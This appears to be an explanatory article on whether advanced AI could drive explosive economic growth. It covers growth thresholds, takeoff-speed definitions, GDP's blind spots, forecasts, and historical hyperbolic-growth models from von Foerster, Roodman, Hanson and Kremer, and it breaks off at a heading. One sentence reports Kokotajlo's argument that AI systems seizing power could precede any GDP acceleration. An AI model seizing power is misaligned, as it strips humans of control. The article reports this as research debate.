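# Could advanced AI cause explosive economic growth? The arguments and the bottleneck objections

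## What counts as explosive growth?

Economists and AI researchers use "explosive growth" to mean economic growth about ten times faster than today's. Most set the threshold at 30% a year for the world economy, which now grows at about 3%. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, and people discuss the possibility now mainly because of artificial intelligence. Some economists argue that if machines could do most of the work that people do, an economy could build its own workforce much as it builds factories, and growth would speed up sharply. Others expect slow parts of the economy, such as construction, regulation, clinical trials and consumers' appetite for more, to keep growth closer to its old pace.

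Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Only final goods and services count, so the flour in a loaf of bread isn't counted twice. Real GDP adjusts for inflation, so it doesn't grow if every price doubles and nothing else changes. Gross world product (GWP) is the real total for the whole world. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projects that GWP will grow by 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027.

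Those figures include population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries. Growth is slower in the technologically leading countries, known as the frontier. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) takes the United States as the frontier and finds that its output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

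### Rates, doubling times and the shape of growth

A growth rate is easier to picture as a doubling time. At 2% a year an economy doubles in 35 years, at 3% in a little over 23, at 10% in about seven, and at 30% in two years and eight months. (The formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), with *g* the yearly rate. For low rates, 70 divided by the percentage comes close.)

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and therefore a constant doubling time, while in superexponential growth the rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth, in which the rate rises so fast that output would reach infinity at a finite date, called a mathematical singularity. This happens, for example, when the growth rate is proportional to output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In the table, all three paths start at an output of 100 and a growth rate of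 3%, compounded continuously.

| Path | What the growth rate does | Output after 10, 20 and 30 years | Rate in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Stays at 3% | 135, 182, 246 | 3% |
| Superexponential, without a singularity | Rises by 0.1 of a point each year | 142, 223, 386 | 6% |
| Hyperbolic | Rises in proportion to output | 143, 250, 1,000 | 30% |

On the hyperbolic path, the first doubling takes almost 17 years, the next about eight and the one after that about four. The path reaches the singularity after 33 years and four months. In year 10, the two accelerating paths are only one point apart, so it is hard to tell the shape of growth from a short run of data.

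*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory by Trammell and Korinek (2020), uses the term "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that keeps rising without limit and "Type II" for infinite output in finite time. They note that basic physics rules out Type II, as well as endless exponential growth. But they take seriously the possibility that an economy could resemble one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or some other limit constrains growth.

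### Inputs and how they combine

Economists explain output with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one is

$$Y = A K^{0.3} L^{0.7}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. This is what economists mean by constant returns to scale, and Trammell and Korinek justify it with a thought experiment: a second earth, with all its people and machines, would presumably produce as much as the first. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because each new machine has fewer workers to go with it. Doubling capital, labour and technology together quadruples output, so returns to all three inputs are increasing.

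Some of these inputs grow when people invest in them. An economy that produces 100 units and puts 20 of them into machines has 20 more machines next year, before wear and tear. No investment made this year yields 20 more adult workers next year. Capital is therefore an accumulable input, while human labour today is not. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) bases its case for explosive growth mainly on the premise that AI would make labour accumulable too. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later version of their survey, describes the limiting case in which machines fully replace workers. Growth then depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number stays fixed, output grows exponentially. If it rises, the stock of robots might double in the first year and triple in the next, and growth is superexponential.

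The last concept is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the relative price of an input falls by 1%, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ%. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price. Suppose machines become a thousand times better at one of two equally important tasks and no better at the other. Total output no more than doubles if σ is 0.5, but rises about 32-fold if σ is 1 and about 266-fold if σ is 2. When σ is below 1, every input is essential, and the one that lags limits total output. Trammell and Korinek report that most estimates of σ between capital and labour as a whole are below 1. Much of the disagreement over AI and growth is about whether that will stay true.

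### The thresholds in use

The usual threshold comes from Davidson, who calls growth explosive when GWP rises by more than 30% in a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth to between 20% and 30% a year, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave any reason to rule that out. The 30% figure is a round number, roughly ten times the present rate, and the growth models show no qualitative change at that point.

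Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research group Epoch AI, keep the 30% threshold but measure growth from the highest GWP in any earlier year, so GWP must exceed 130% of that peak. They count output as statistical agencies measure it, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with new products included and prices sampled often enough.

"Ten times the frontier rate" is a slightly easier test to pass than ten times the growth rate of GWP. Ten times 2% growth in output per person is 20%, while ten times 3% growth in GWP is 30%. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on the subject, the economist Matt Clancy calculates that ten years of 20% growth would still equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. The higher threshold also requires more automation. In the simulations behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth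 can pass 20% once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, but reaching 30% growth takes automation of roughly 50% to 70% of them.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets a much lower threshold, based on total factor productivity (TFP). It requires TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). TFP growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of measured capital and labour. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) contrasts TFP with labour productivity, which is GDP per hour worked. If average TFP growth were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3% to 5%. With capital earning a third of income and growing in step with output, output per person would then rise by about 4.5% to 7.5%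 a year. AI could therefore count as "transformative" while growth stayed far below anything Davidson would call explosive.

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of the same agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists definitions that don't use growth rates, such as AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. It also notes that these definitions are problematic because the tasks people do change over time, and machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what workers did in 1800.

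AI researchers often use doubling times instead, because they want to know how abruptly the change, which they call "takeoff", would come. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes two ways to classify takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls it slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would come close to the usual threshold for explosive growth, and would probably cross it on the way to the one-year doubling.

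Christiano's test measures only output, which can lag behind the technology. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI improves steadily for years but has little economic effect until just before it can take over most work. GDP would then jump, and the takeoff would count as fast even though the engineering had been gradual. A commenter under another copy of the essay, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, replied with a numerical example in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to parity, which together with ordinary growth had already doubled the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow. This result depends on how fast AI output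 grows. If it grew tenfold a year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI still produced only an eighth as much as people, and no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast.

### Hard cases

A single year of growth can meet the 30% threshold, though a reader may take "explosive growth" to mean decades of acceleration. Suppose a burst of automation lifts GWP from 100 to 131 in one year, and growth then drops back to 3%. The world has gained about nine years of normal growth at once. This counts as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, and they seem to intend that, since one of their three arguments concerns a surge in output that might be temporary.

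Measuring growth against the "highest value in any earlier year" excludes recovery from a disaster. Suppose a war or pandemic cut GWP from 100 to 60, and it then climbed back to 84 the next year. A simple growth-rate test would count this 40% rise as explosive growth, even though the world would still be poorer than before the disaster. Measured against the old peak of 100, GWP would have to pass 130 to qualify.

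Growth could also be explosive in just one country. If an economy with a quarter of world output grew by 30% while the rest grew by 3%, GWP would rise by just under 10%, so a global threshold would miss the country's explosive growth. A national test would catch it. The wager *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) uses one, and its outcome depends on whether US real GDP per person rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year, counting only humans as persons.

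A boom in factories, robots and power stations is harder to classify if GDP figures fail to show it. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, two forecasters who disagree about AI, allowed for this case in a bet reproduced in the post *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett's side wins if either GWP or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak before 2043. Energy is a physical quantity, so statisticians don't have to decide what it is worth. But an economy that grew mainly through better software and medicines could pass the GWP test while its energy use barely rose, so energy works better as an additional test than as a replacement for GWP.

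In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that someone worried about AI systems seizing power should not wait for GDP to accelerate, because the takeover might come first. That is a good reason not to rely on GDP growth as a warning sign, but GDP is still a sensible measure of economic growth itself.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP records market transactions, but much of what AI provides is free. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which in May 2025 had an estimated 400 million weekly users and about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. Well over nine in ten of those users paid nothing, and household consumption in the national accounts does not show what they received.

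GDP also misses some improvements in quality. Statisticians are supposed to count a better product as more output. They do this reasonably well for cars, whose features they can list, but for services they often fall back on cost or revenue. If an AI system helps a hospital diagnose more accurately for less money, recorded output may stay flat or even fall. Coyle and Poquiz extend the point to whole processes. A chatbot that sorts patients correctly, or software that speeds up legal work, removes transactions that used to count towards GDP, so measured output can fall while people are better off. The accounts also leave out time saved at home.

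The errors on their list mostly cause measured growth to understate true growth. It would therefore be hard to attribute a measured rate of 30% to these errors, but true growth could be much higher than a measured 5%.

Even if statisticians recorded every transaction, real GDP could grow slowly while the output of some goods rose enormously. GDP combines different goods by market value, so the growth of each good counts in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose the output of robots doubles in a year, buyers devote 5% of their spending to robots, and everything else grows by 2%. GDP grows by 6.9%. A good's share of spending can also shrink as the good becomes plentiful. Food was once scarce and took a large part of most incomes. Because other goods are poor substitutes for it, its share of spending fell as it became abundant. Once people spend little on a good, even a thousandfold increase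 in its output adds very little to GDP growth.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, takes this to its limit. His colleague Anson Ho sums up the argument as saying that, in principle, technology could advance many orders of magnitude faster with little change in real GDP growth. New goods can produce this result even if there is no job that only humans can do. In *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, a summary of two related notes, Trammell accepts that full automation speeds up GDP growth in standard models, but finds that this conclusion can fail once the models include goods that do not yet exist. If spending keeps moving to the latest inventions, the enormous growth in older goods counts for less and less. Trammell shows that this is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. Still, it means that evidence that machines will multiply very fast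 does not settle whether GDP will grow by 30%.

### From rates to levels

Growth rates sound small but compound quickly. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the annual rate. An economy that becomes *m* times as large in 15 years has grown by $m^{1/15} - 1$ a year. Moll and Imas (2026) calculate in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. After another 15 years at those rates, people would be four times and a hundred times as rich as today, respectively. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 51 times its present size after 15 years.

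If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same total. For example, if the economy grows 2% a year for the first five years, it must grow almost 25% a year for the next ten to be ten times its original size by year 15.

Moll and Imas expect this exercise to lower people's forecasts, and it probably does, but it is weaker as an argument about what will happen. At 2% a year, output per person at the frontier has risen roughly twentyfold in 150 years, and few people at the start of that period would have found such a rise believable either. The levels do show how large the claim is, since becoming ten times as rich in 15 years would mean fitting in about 116 years of growth at 2% a year.

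Forecasts of annual growth differ by a factor of six or more. Moll and Imas call 4% to 5% a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years and think rates above 10% are extremely unlikely. They cite a forecast of 10% to 15% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. At Davos in January 2026 he had spoken of 5% to 10% growth alongside 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth reaches about 18% with full automation within 20 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to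 expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They read this as 100% a year, though three doublings in a decade would need only 23% a year.

By the 30% definition, only Aschenbrenner and Douglas (as Moll and Imas read him) predict explosive growth. Amodei's figures fall short of 30%, though they are well above the frontier's long-run rate of about 2% per person. The time frames also differ. Davidson asks whether growth could pass 30% in any year before 2100, while Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100 and consider only the next decade and a half, so their conclusions are compatible.

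## Has growth been speeding up throughout history?

World output has doubled about every 30 years since 1820. In the nearly 12,000 years before that, it took more than 1,300 years to double on average. These doubling times follow from estimates that David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, assembled for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and explained to general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars.

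Growth is far faster than it used to be, but researchers disagree about how it sped up. If the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy ever since the Stone Age, extrapolating that trend gives explosive growth within decades, and the steady 2% a year in frontier economies looks like a pause. If growth instead jumped once or twice and held steady in between, we can't use the past to predict when another jump would come.

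### How hyperbolic growth works

Exponential growth at a rate *s* follows the equation *dY/dt* = *sY*. Hyperbolic growth needs only a larger exponent:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^{1+B}, \qquad B > 0$$

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a growth rate of $sY^B$, which rises as output rises. *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. Doubling output doubles the growth rate if *B* is 1 and raises it by about 41% if *B* is 0.5.

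To find the path of output, move everything containing *Y* to one side, so that $Y^{-(1+B)}\,dY = s\,dt$, and integrate. With $Y_0$ as output at time zero, the result is

$$Y^{-B} = Y_0^{-B} - Bst$$

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time $t^* = Y_0^{-B}/(Bs)$. Writing the equation in terms of *t*\* gives

$$Y = \left[Bs(t^* - t)\right]^{-1/B}$$

As *t* approaches *t*\*, the bracket shrinks to zero. Its exponent is negative, so output goes to infinity.

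The growth rate is $1/[B(t^*-t)]$, so it depends only on *B* and the time left before the singularity, $t^*-t$. If *B* is 1, growth is 1% a year when the singularity is 100 years away and 10% a year when it is 10 years away. Each doubling takes the same fraction of the remaining time, which is half when *B* is 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

### The population formula of 1960

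The best-known use of this equation concerned people rather than output. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, as Shendruk (2026) recounts in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The estimates ran from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted formula was

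$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the year. The exponent, 0.99, is 1/*B*, so *B* was almost exactly 1. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and it reached infinity in mid-November 2026. Von Foerster and his colleagues named Friday the 13th. That was von Foerster's birthday and the choice of day was a joke, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* for Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

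For the start of 1975, with 51.87 years left, the formula gives 3.6 billion people. The true number was higher. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* (1977), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, writing in September 1976, put world population at just past 4 billion. For the start of 2020, with 6.87 years left, the formula gives almost 27 billion, but fewer than 8 billion people were alive.

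The errors have opposite signs because population first grew faster than the formula implied, then more slowly. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, when the formula implied only 1.7%. The growth rate has since halved, while the formula's rate for 2020 was 14%. *Science* printed follow-ups in 1975 and 1987, the second titled "Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby lists on his website. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy in about 1993.

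About 8.3 billion people were alive when the predicted date came, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The forecast missed by more than its margin of error, since moving the singularity to 2032 would still imply more than 30 billion people today. Cohen attributed the miss to von Foerster's failure to allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

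Von Foerster probably never expected the curve to continue. Time reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), who recalls discussing the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek case for limiting population before the planet's finite resources did. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of keeping births equal to deaths. The curve's failure as a forecast still matters for the economic version. It had fitted nearly two thousand years of estimates and then worked for another three decades, but less than thirty years after that it was wrong by a factor of more than three.

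### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman applied the same equation to GWP, which he thinks measures the capacity to innovate better than population does. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a standard estimate of bare subsistence. He leaves out earlier dates because the figures are even more speculative and because ideas may have spread quite differently before people had language.

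He then adds randomness. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions all change the course of growth, and in a system that feeds on its own size, a shock has lasting effects. If people invent the wheel a thousand years late, everything that builds on it comes later too. A random model can represent this. It also copes with uneven data, and Roodman's first two observations are 5,000 years apart while the last two are nine years apart. He hoped, too, that randomness would make an infinite outcome merely possible instead of certain. His equation is

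$$dY = (sY^{1+B} + \delta Y)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

The first term represents hyperbolic growth. The second, with *δ* below zero, represents decay, such as machines wearing out and knowledge being lost. In the third, *dW* is a random change at every instant, and *σ* sets its size. Roodman chose the square-root form because it keeps the equation solvable, and he accepts that it may misstate how random history has been.

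Next he finds the values of *s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ* that make the observed series most probable, taking each observation as the starting point for the next. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time GWP increases by a factor of about 3.5.

To see how well the model matches history, Roodman ran it 10,000 times from the Stone Age starting point. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because he fitted the parameters to the same data and the simulated histories differ enormously. In a sample of twenty, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE and others have not done so by 5000 CE.

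In a harder test, he refitted the model for each date from 1600 on using only earlier observations, simulated forward to that date, and recorded the actual figure's percentile among the simulated outcomes. If the model were correct, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern over time. Instead, GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low.

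When the model starts from gross world product in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The model's probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, so an explosion is almost certain in the model even with randomness included.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, because innovations take time to spread and the earth receives a limited amount of energy. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could either shoot upwards or collapse. In one of his simulations, the economy uses up natural resources as it grows, and the takeoff turns into a crash. If the long-run pattern does continue, he thinks AI is the most likely route to another economic explosion, but he thinks the model indicates direction at most.

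### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history with exponential curves instead of a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he treats world output since 2 million BCE as a combination of a few processes, or modes, each growing at its own constant rate. A new mode starts small and has little effect on the total until it overtakes the old one. His preferred version has three modes.

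| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

Hanson's model gives industry a growth rate of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never reached. This is because the change from farming to industry is very gradual in the model, and the world is still in the middle of it. Hanson put the actual doubling time in 2000 at about 15 years. A simpler version of the model, which adds up four exponential processes, also gives the latest growth mode a doubling time of 15 years.

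Hanson's preferred version misses the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola he could fit, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors his curve because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three. Better evidence for his approach is that the four-process version, fitted only to data up to 1900, predicts that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold.

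Hanson also used the modes to forecast the next one. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and another jump of that size would bring a doubling time of about two weeks. He expected such a jump within a century, if faster growth is possible. But he based this on only two transitions, plus a third from the evolution of animal brains. His estimates of the timing also depend heavily on the method he uses. If each mode multiplies the economy by a similar amount, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075.

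His preferred version also fits recent growth poorly. If industry drew level with farming in 2020, growth in that period should have been halfway between the two modes' rates, at about 5.7% a year, but it was closer to 3%. This counts less against the general idea of modes than against the fitted numbers, because the general idea predicts long stretches of steady growth.

### What anyone knows about output before 1500

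Nobody measured GWP before modern times, so for most of the period economic historians estimate the population and multiply it by a guess at income per person. They base the population estimates on scattered censuses and on how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of Roodman's early numbers, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but much of that agreement comes from authors copying and adjusting one another's figures. A database built for climate research gives the uncertainty as ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

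Income per person is even less certain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it fell slightly in the first millennium, from $467 to $453, and then rose to $566 by 1500. Brad De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494 over the same millennium and growing very little after that. For dates between Maddison's estimates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. This makes average income fall slightly after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe.

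Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between ancient and modern growth, but they can easily hide a real change in growth between two ancient dates or create a false one. For example, if estimated output rose by half between the years 1 and 1000, it grew by about 0.04% a year. But if the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher than the estimate, there was no growth.

Roodman checked how much this matters by lowering all the early figures together, with the largest cuts for the oldest, and then raising them in the same way. The median explosion date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively, so a consistent bias in the ancient numbers would make little difference. He did not test what would happen if some of the figures were too high and others too low, which is the kind of error that could produce a false acceleration.

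### How much depends on the Industrial Revolution

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made the fullest case against the hyperbolic reading in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). On that reading, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Garfinkel reviewed the population estimates and several archaeological datasets. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that the evidence supports almost nothing else. A single great change in how economies work would explain that evidence just as well as a law of continuous acceleration.

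Roodman's own figures make it hard to tell a hyperbola from two periods of constant growth. Growth of 0.05% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1820, then 2.3% a year, would take GWP from his first figure to his last, passing through $741 billion in 1820. For a hyperbola to fit, growth must also have accelerated within each period. The data before 1820 are too poor to settle whether it did, while the good data since then show that acceleration stopped partway through.

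The graph that makes the hyperbola look convincing is little help here. Roodman plots GWP against the number of years left before the 2047 singularity, with both scales logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 years before the singularity is as wide as the stretch from 100 years to 10. This makes the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from the line, and it would do the same to many other departures from the trend.

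The model's error for 1820 is unusual but not large enough to force anyone to abandon the theory. Fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave about a one in twenty chance that GWP would be as high as it was in 1820. Roodman also argues that anyone who claims a complete break with the past needs a reason, since one equation is simpler than two eras with separate rules. That argument would be more convincing if the same equation had not then overpredicted growth.

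### The years since 1960

In the preferred fit, the observations fall lower and lower in the predicted range from 1960 onwards. One low observation could be chance, but a long run of them, after a run of high ones in the nineteenth century, means the model leaves out something that lasts for decades. The model's margin of 16 years around 2047 assumes that shocks are independent and that the equation is right, so the true uncertainty must be much larger.

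With *B* at 0.55 and 28 years left, the formula for the growth rate gives growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. GWP actually grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. According to the model, that doubling should have raised the growth rate by almost half, but the IMF still projects growth of between 3% and 3.5% for 2026 and 2027.

As a result, the predicted date keeps moving later. Hanson's hyperbola, fitted to data up to 2000, reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's series gives a median date of 2031 with data up to 2000, and adding data up to 2019 moves it sixteen years later, to 2047. If we keep his value of *B* but start from today's 3% growth and ignore the random shocks, growth reaches 30% in about 2080 and the curve reaches infinity in the late 2080s.

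Growth at the frontier has also been steadier than world totals suggest, because poorer countries have been catching up. US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while Roodman reports that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Together, these figures suggest that growth in total output at the frontier has slowed over two centuries. Roodman's model fitted badly when he applied it to income per person in France, as a stand-in for the frontier. In the median simulated history, income reached infinity before 6600 BCE.

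Roodman replies that the slowdown may be temporary. He points out that a burst of innovation ended each earlier slowdown. That could happen again, and sixty years is a short time compared with twelve thousand years. But a hyperbola predicts more and more change in each decade as its end date approaches, so a slowdown in recent decades is much stronger evidence against it than a similar one in the Middle Ages would be.

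### What survives

Growth has clearly risen greatly, even though the ancient data are poor. If Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE were ten times too high or ten times too low, average growth before 1820 would still be between 0.03% and 0.07% a year. Growth since then has been at least thirty times faster. Someone in 1700 who projected the previous few thousand years forward would have been badly wrong, so a century and a half of steady growth at the frontier does not show that growth can't change again.

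The dates deserve very little weight because they come from a curve that has failed for population and has overpredicted output since 1960. Von Foerster's formula went wrong when people began to have fewer children, which he couldn't have foreseen from his 24 population estimates. Hanson's version avoids a fixed singularity, but we can't infer from two or three past jumps when the next will come, or whether there will be one. The record makes another acceleration believable but doesn't show that it is likely. Its likelihood depends on what caused the earlier ones and whether AI could do the same.

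## Why would growth accelerate, and why did it stop?

The main explanation for accelerating growth starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program once someone has written it. Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, but on the number of machines per person. A larger population doesn't leave each person with fewer ideas to use, and it includes more people who might have new ones.

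For most of history, better technology led to more people, because a society that grew more food could keep more children alive. This created a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output raised the population, and a larger population had more ideas.

### Kremer's model

The economist Michael Kremer put this loop into equations. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts with an economy that has a fixed amount of land:

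$$Y = A N^{1-\theta}$$

Here *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *N* is population and *θ* measures how much limited land holds back output. If *θ* is 1/3, doubling the population raises output by only 59%, so output per person, $A/N^{\theta}$, falls.

Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above some basic level and shrinks when it is below. Population settles where income equals that level, so $N^{\theta}$ is proportional to *A*, and *θ* times the growth rate of population equals the growth rate of technology. If *θ* is 1/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income.

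The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at a rate *cN*, where *c* is inventiveness per person. Combining the two results gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{c}{\theta}\,N$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with *B* equal to 1, the same curve that von Foerster fitted in 1960 without an economic theory.

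The equation applies to the whole group of people who can learn from one another, however slowly, so it doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from everywhere.

The Malthusian assumption holds up fairly well over long periods. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared pre-industrial societies and found that better technology increased their populations but not their incomes per person. But the adjustment was slow. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that in England a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that the population took more than a century to recover half the loss from a plague. Incomes could therefore stay high for generations, whereas Kremer's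 simple model holds them constant.

### Two tests of the model

Kremer first tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990. He regressed the population growth rate on population and found that each extra billion people went with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, almost exactly the slope that von Foerster's formula implies. The regression line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. The result was similar when he dropped the data from before 200 BCE.

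Growth rates also rose before industrialization. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then to 1 CE, and by 0.073% a year from 1 CE to 1600.

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer had considered whether historians' own theories might bias such numbers. He argued that any bias would work against his hypothesis, because McEvedy and Jones, who supplied most of his data, believed that growth came in bursts followed by plateaus. That addresses deliberate smoothing, but the early figures are still guesses. His regression also can't easily distinguish a continuous acceleration from one large jump, because recent decades dominate it.

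Roodman replied to Garfinkel that the exact value of *B* matters less than whether it is above zero. He is right, but the same noisy data can't rule out a value of zero for the centuries before 1500.

Kremer's other test uses almost no ancient population counts. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated several groups of people for more than 11,000 years. If the groups began with similar technology and similar numbers per square kilometre, the largest landmass had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest. Kremer set the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated the densities it implied for the other landmasses.

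| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order as land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and they had lost the knowledge of how to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

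This is better evidence than the population series, but it is still only four or five cases whose ranking everyone knew in advance. A large continent also has more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking without any effect from the number of inventors. The model also fits the actual population densities less well than it fits their ranking. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density, and matching the Old World requires a feedback more than six times as strong as the one Kremer found in the world population series. He suggests that part of the gap comes from undercounting early populations and from treating sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to Eurasia.

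### Where the loop broke

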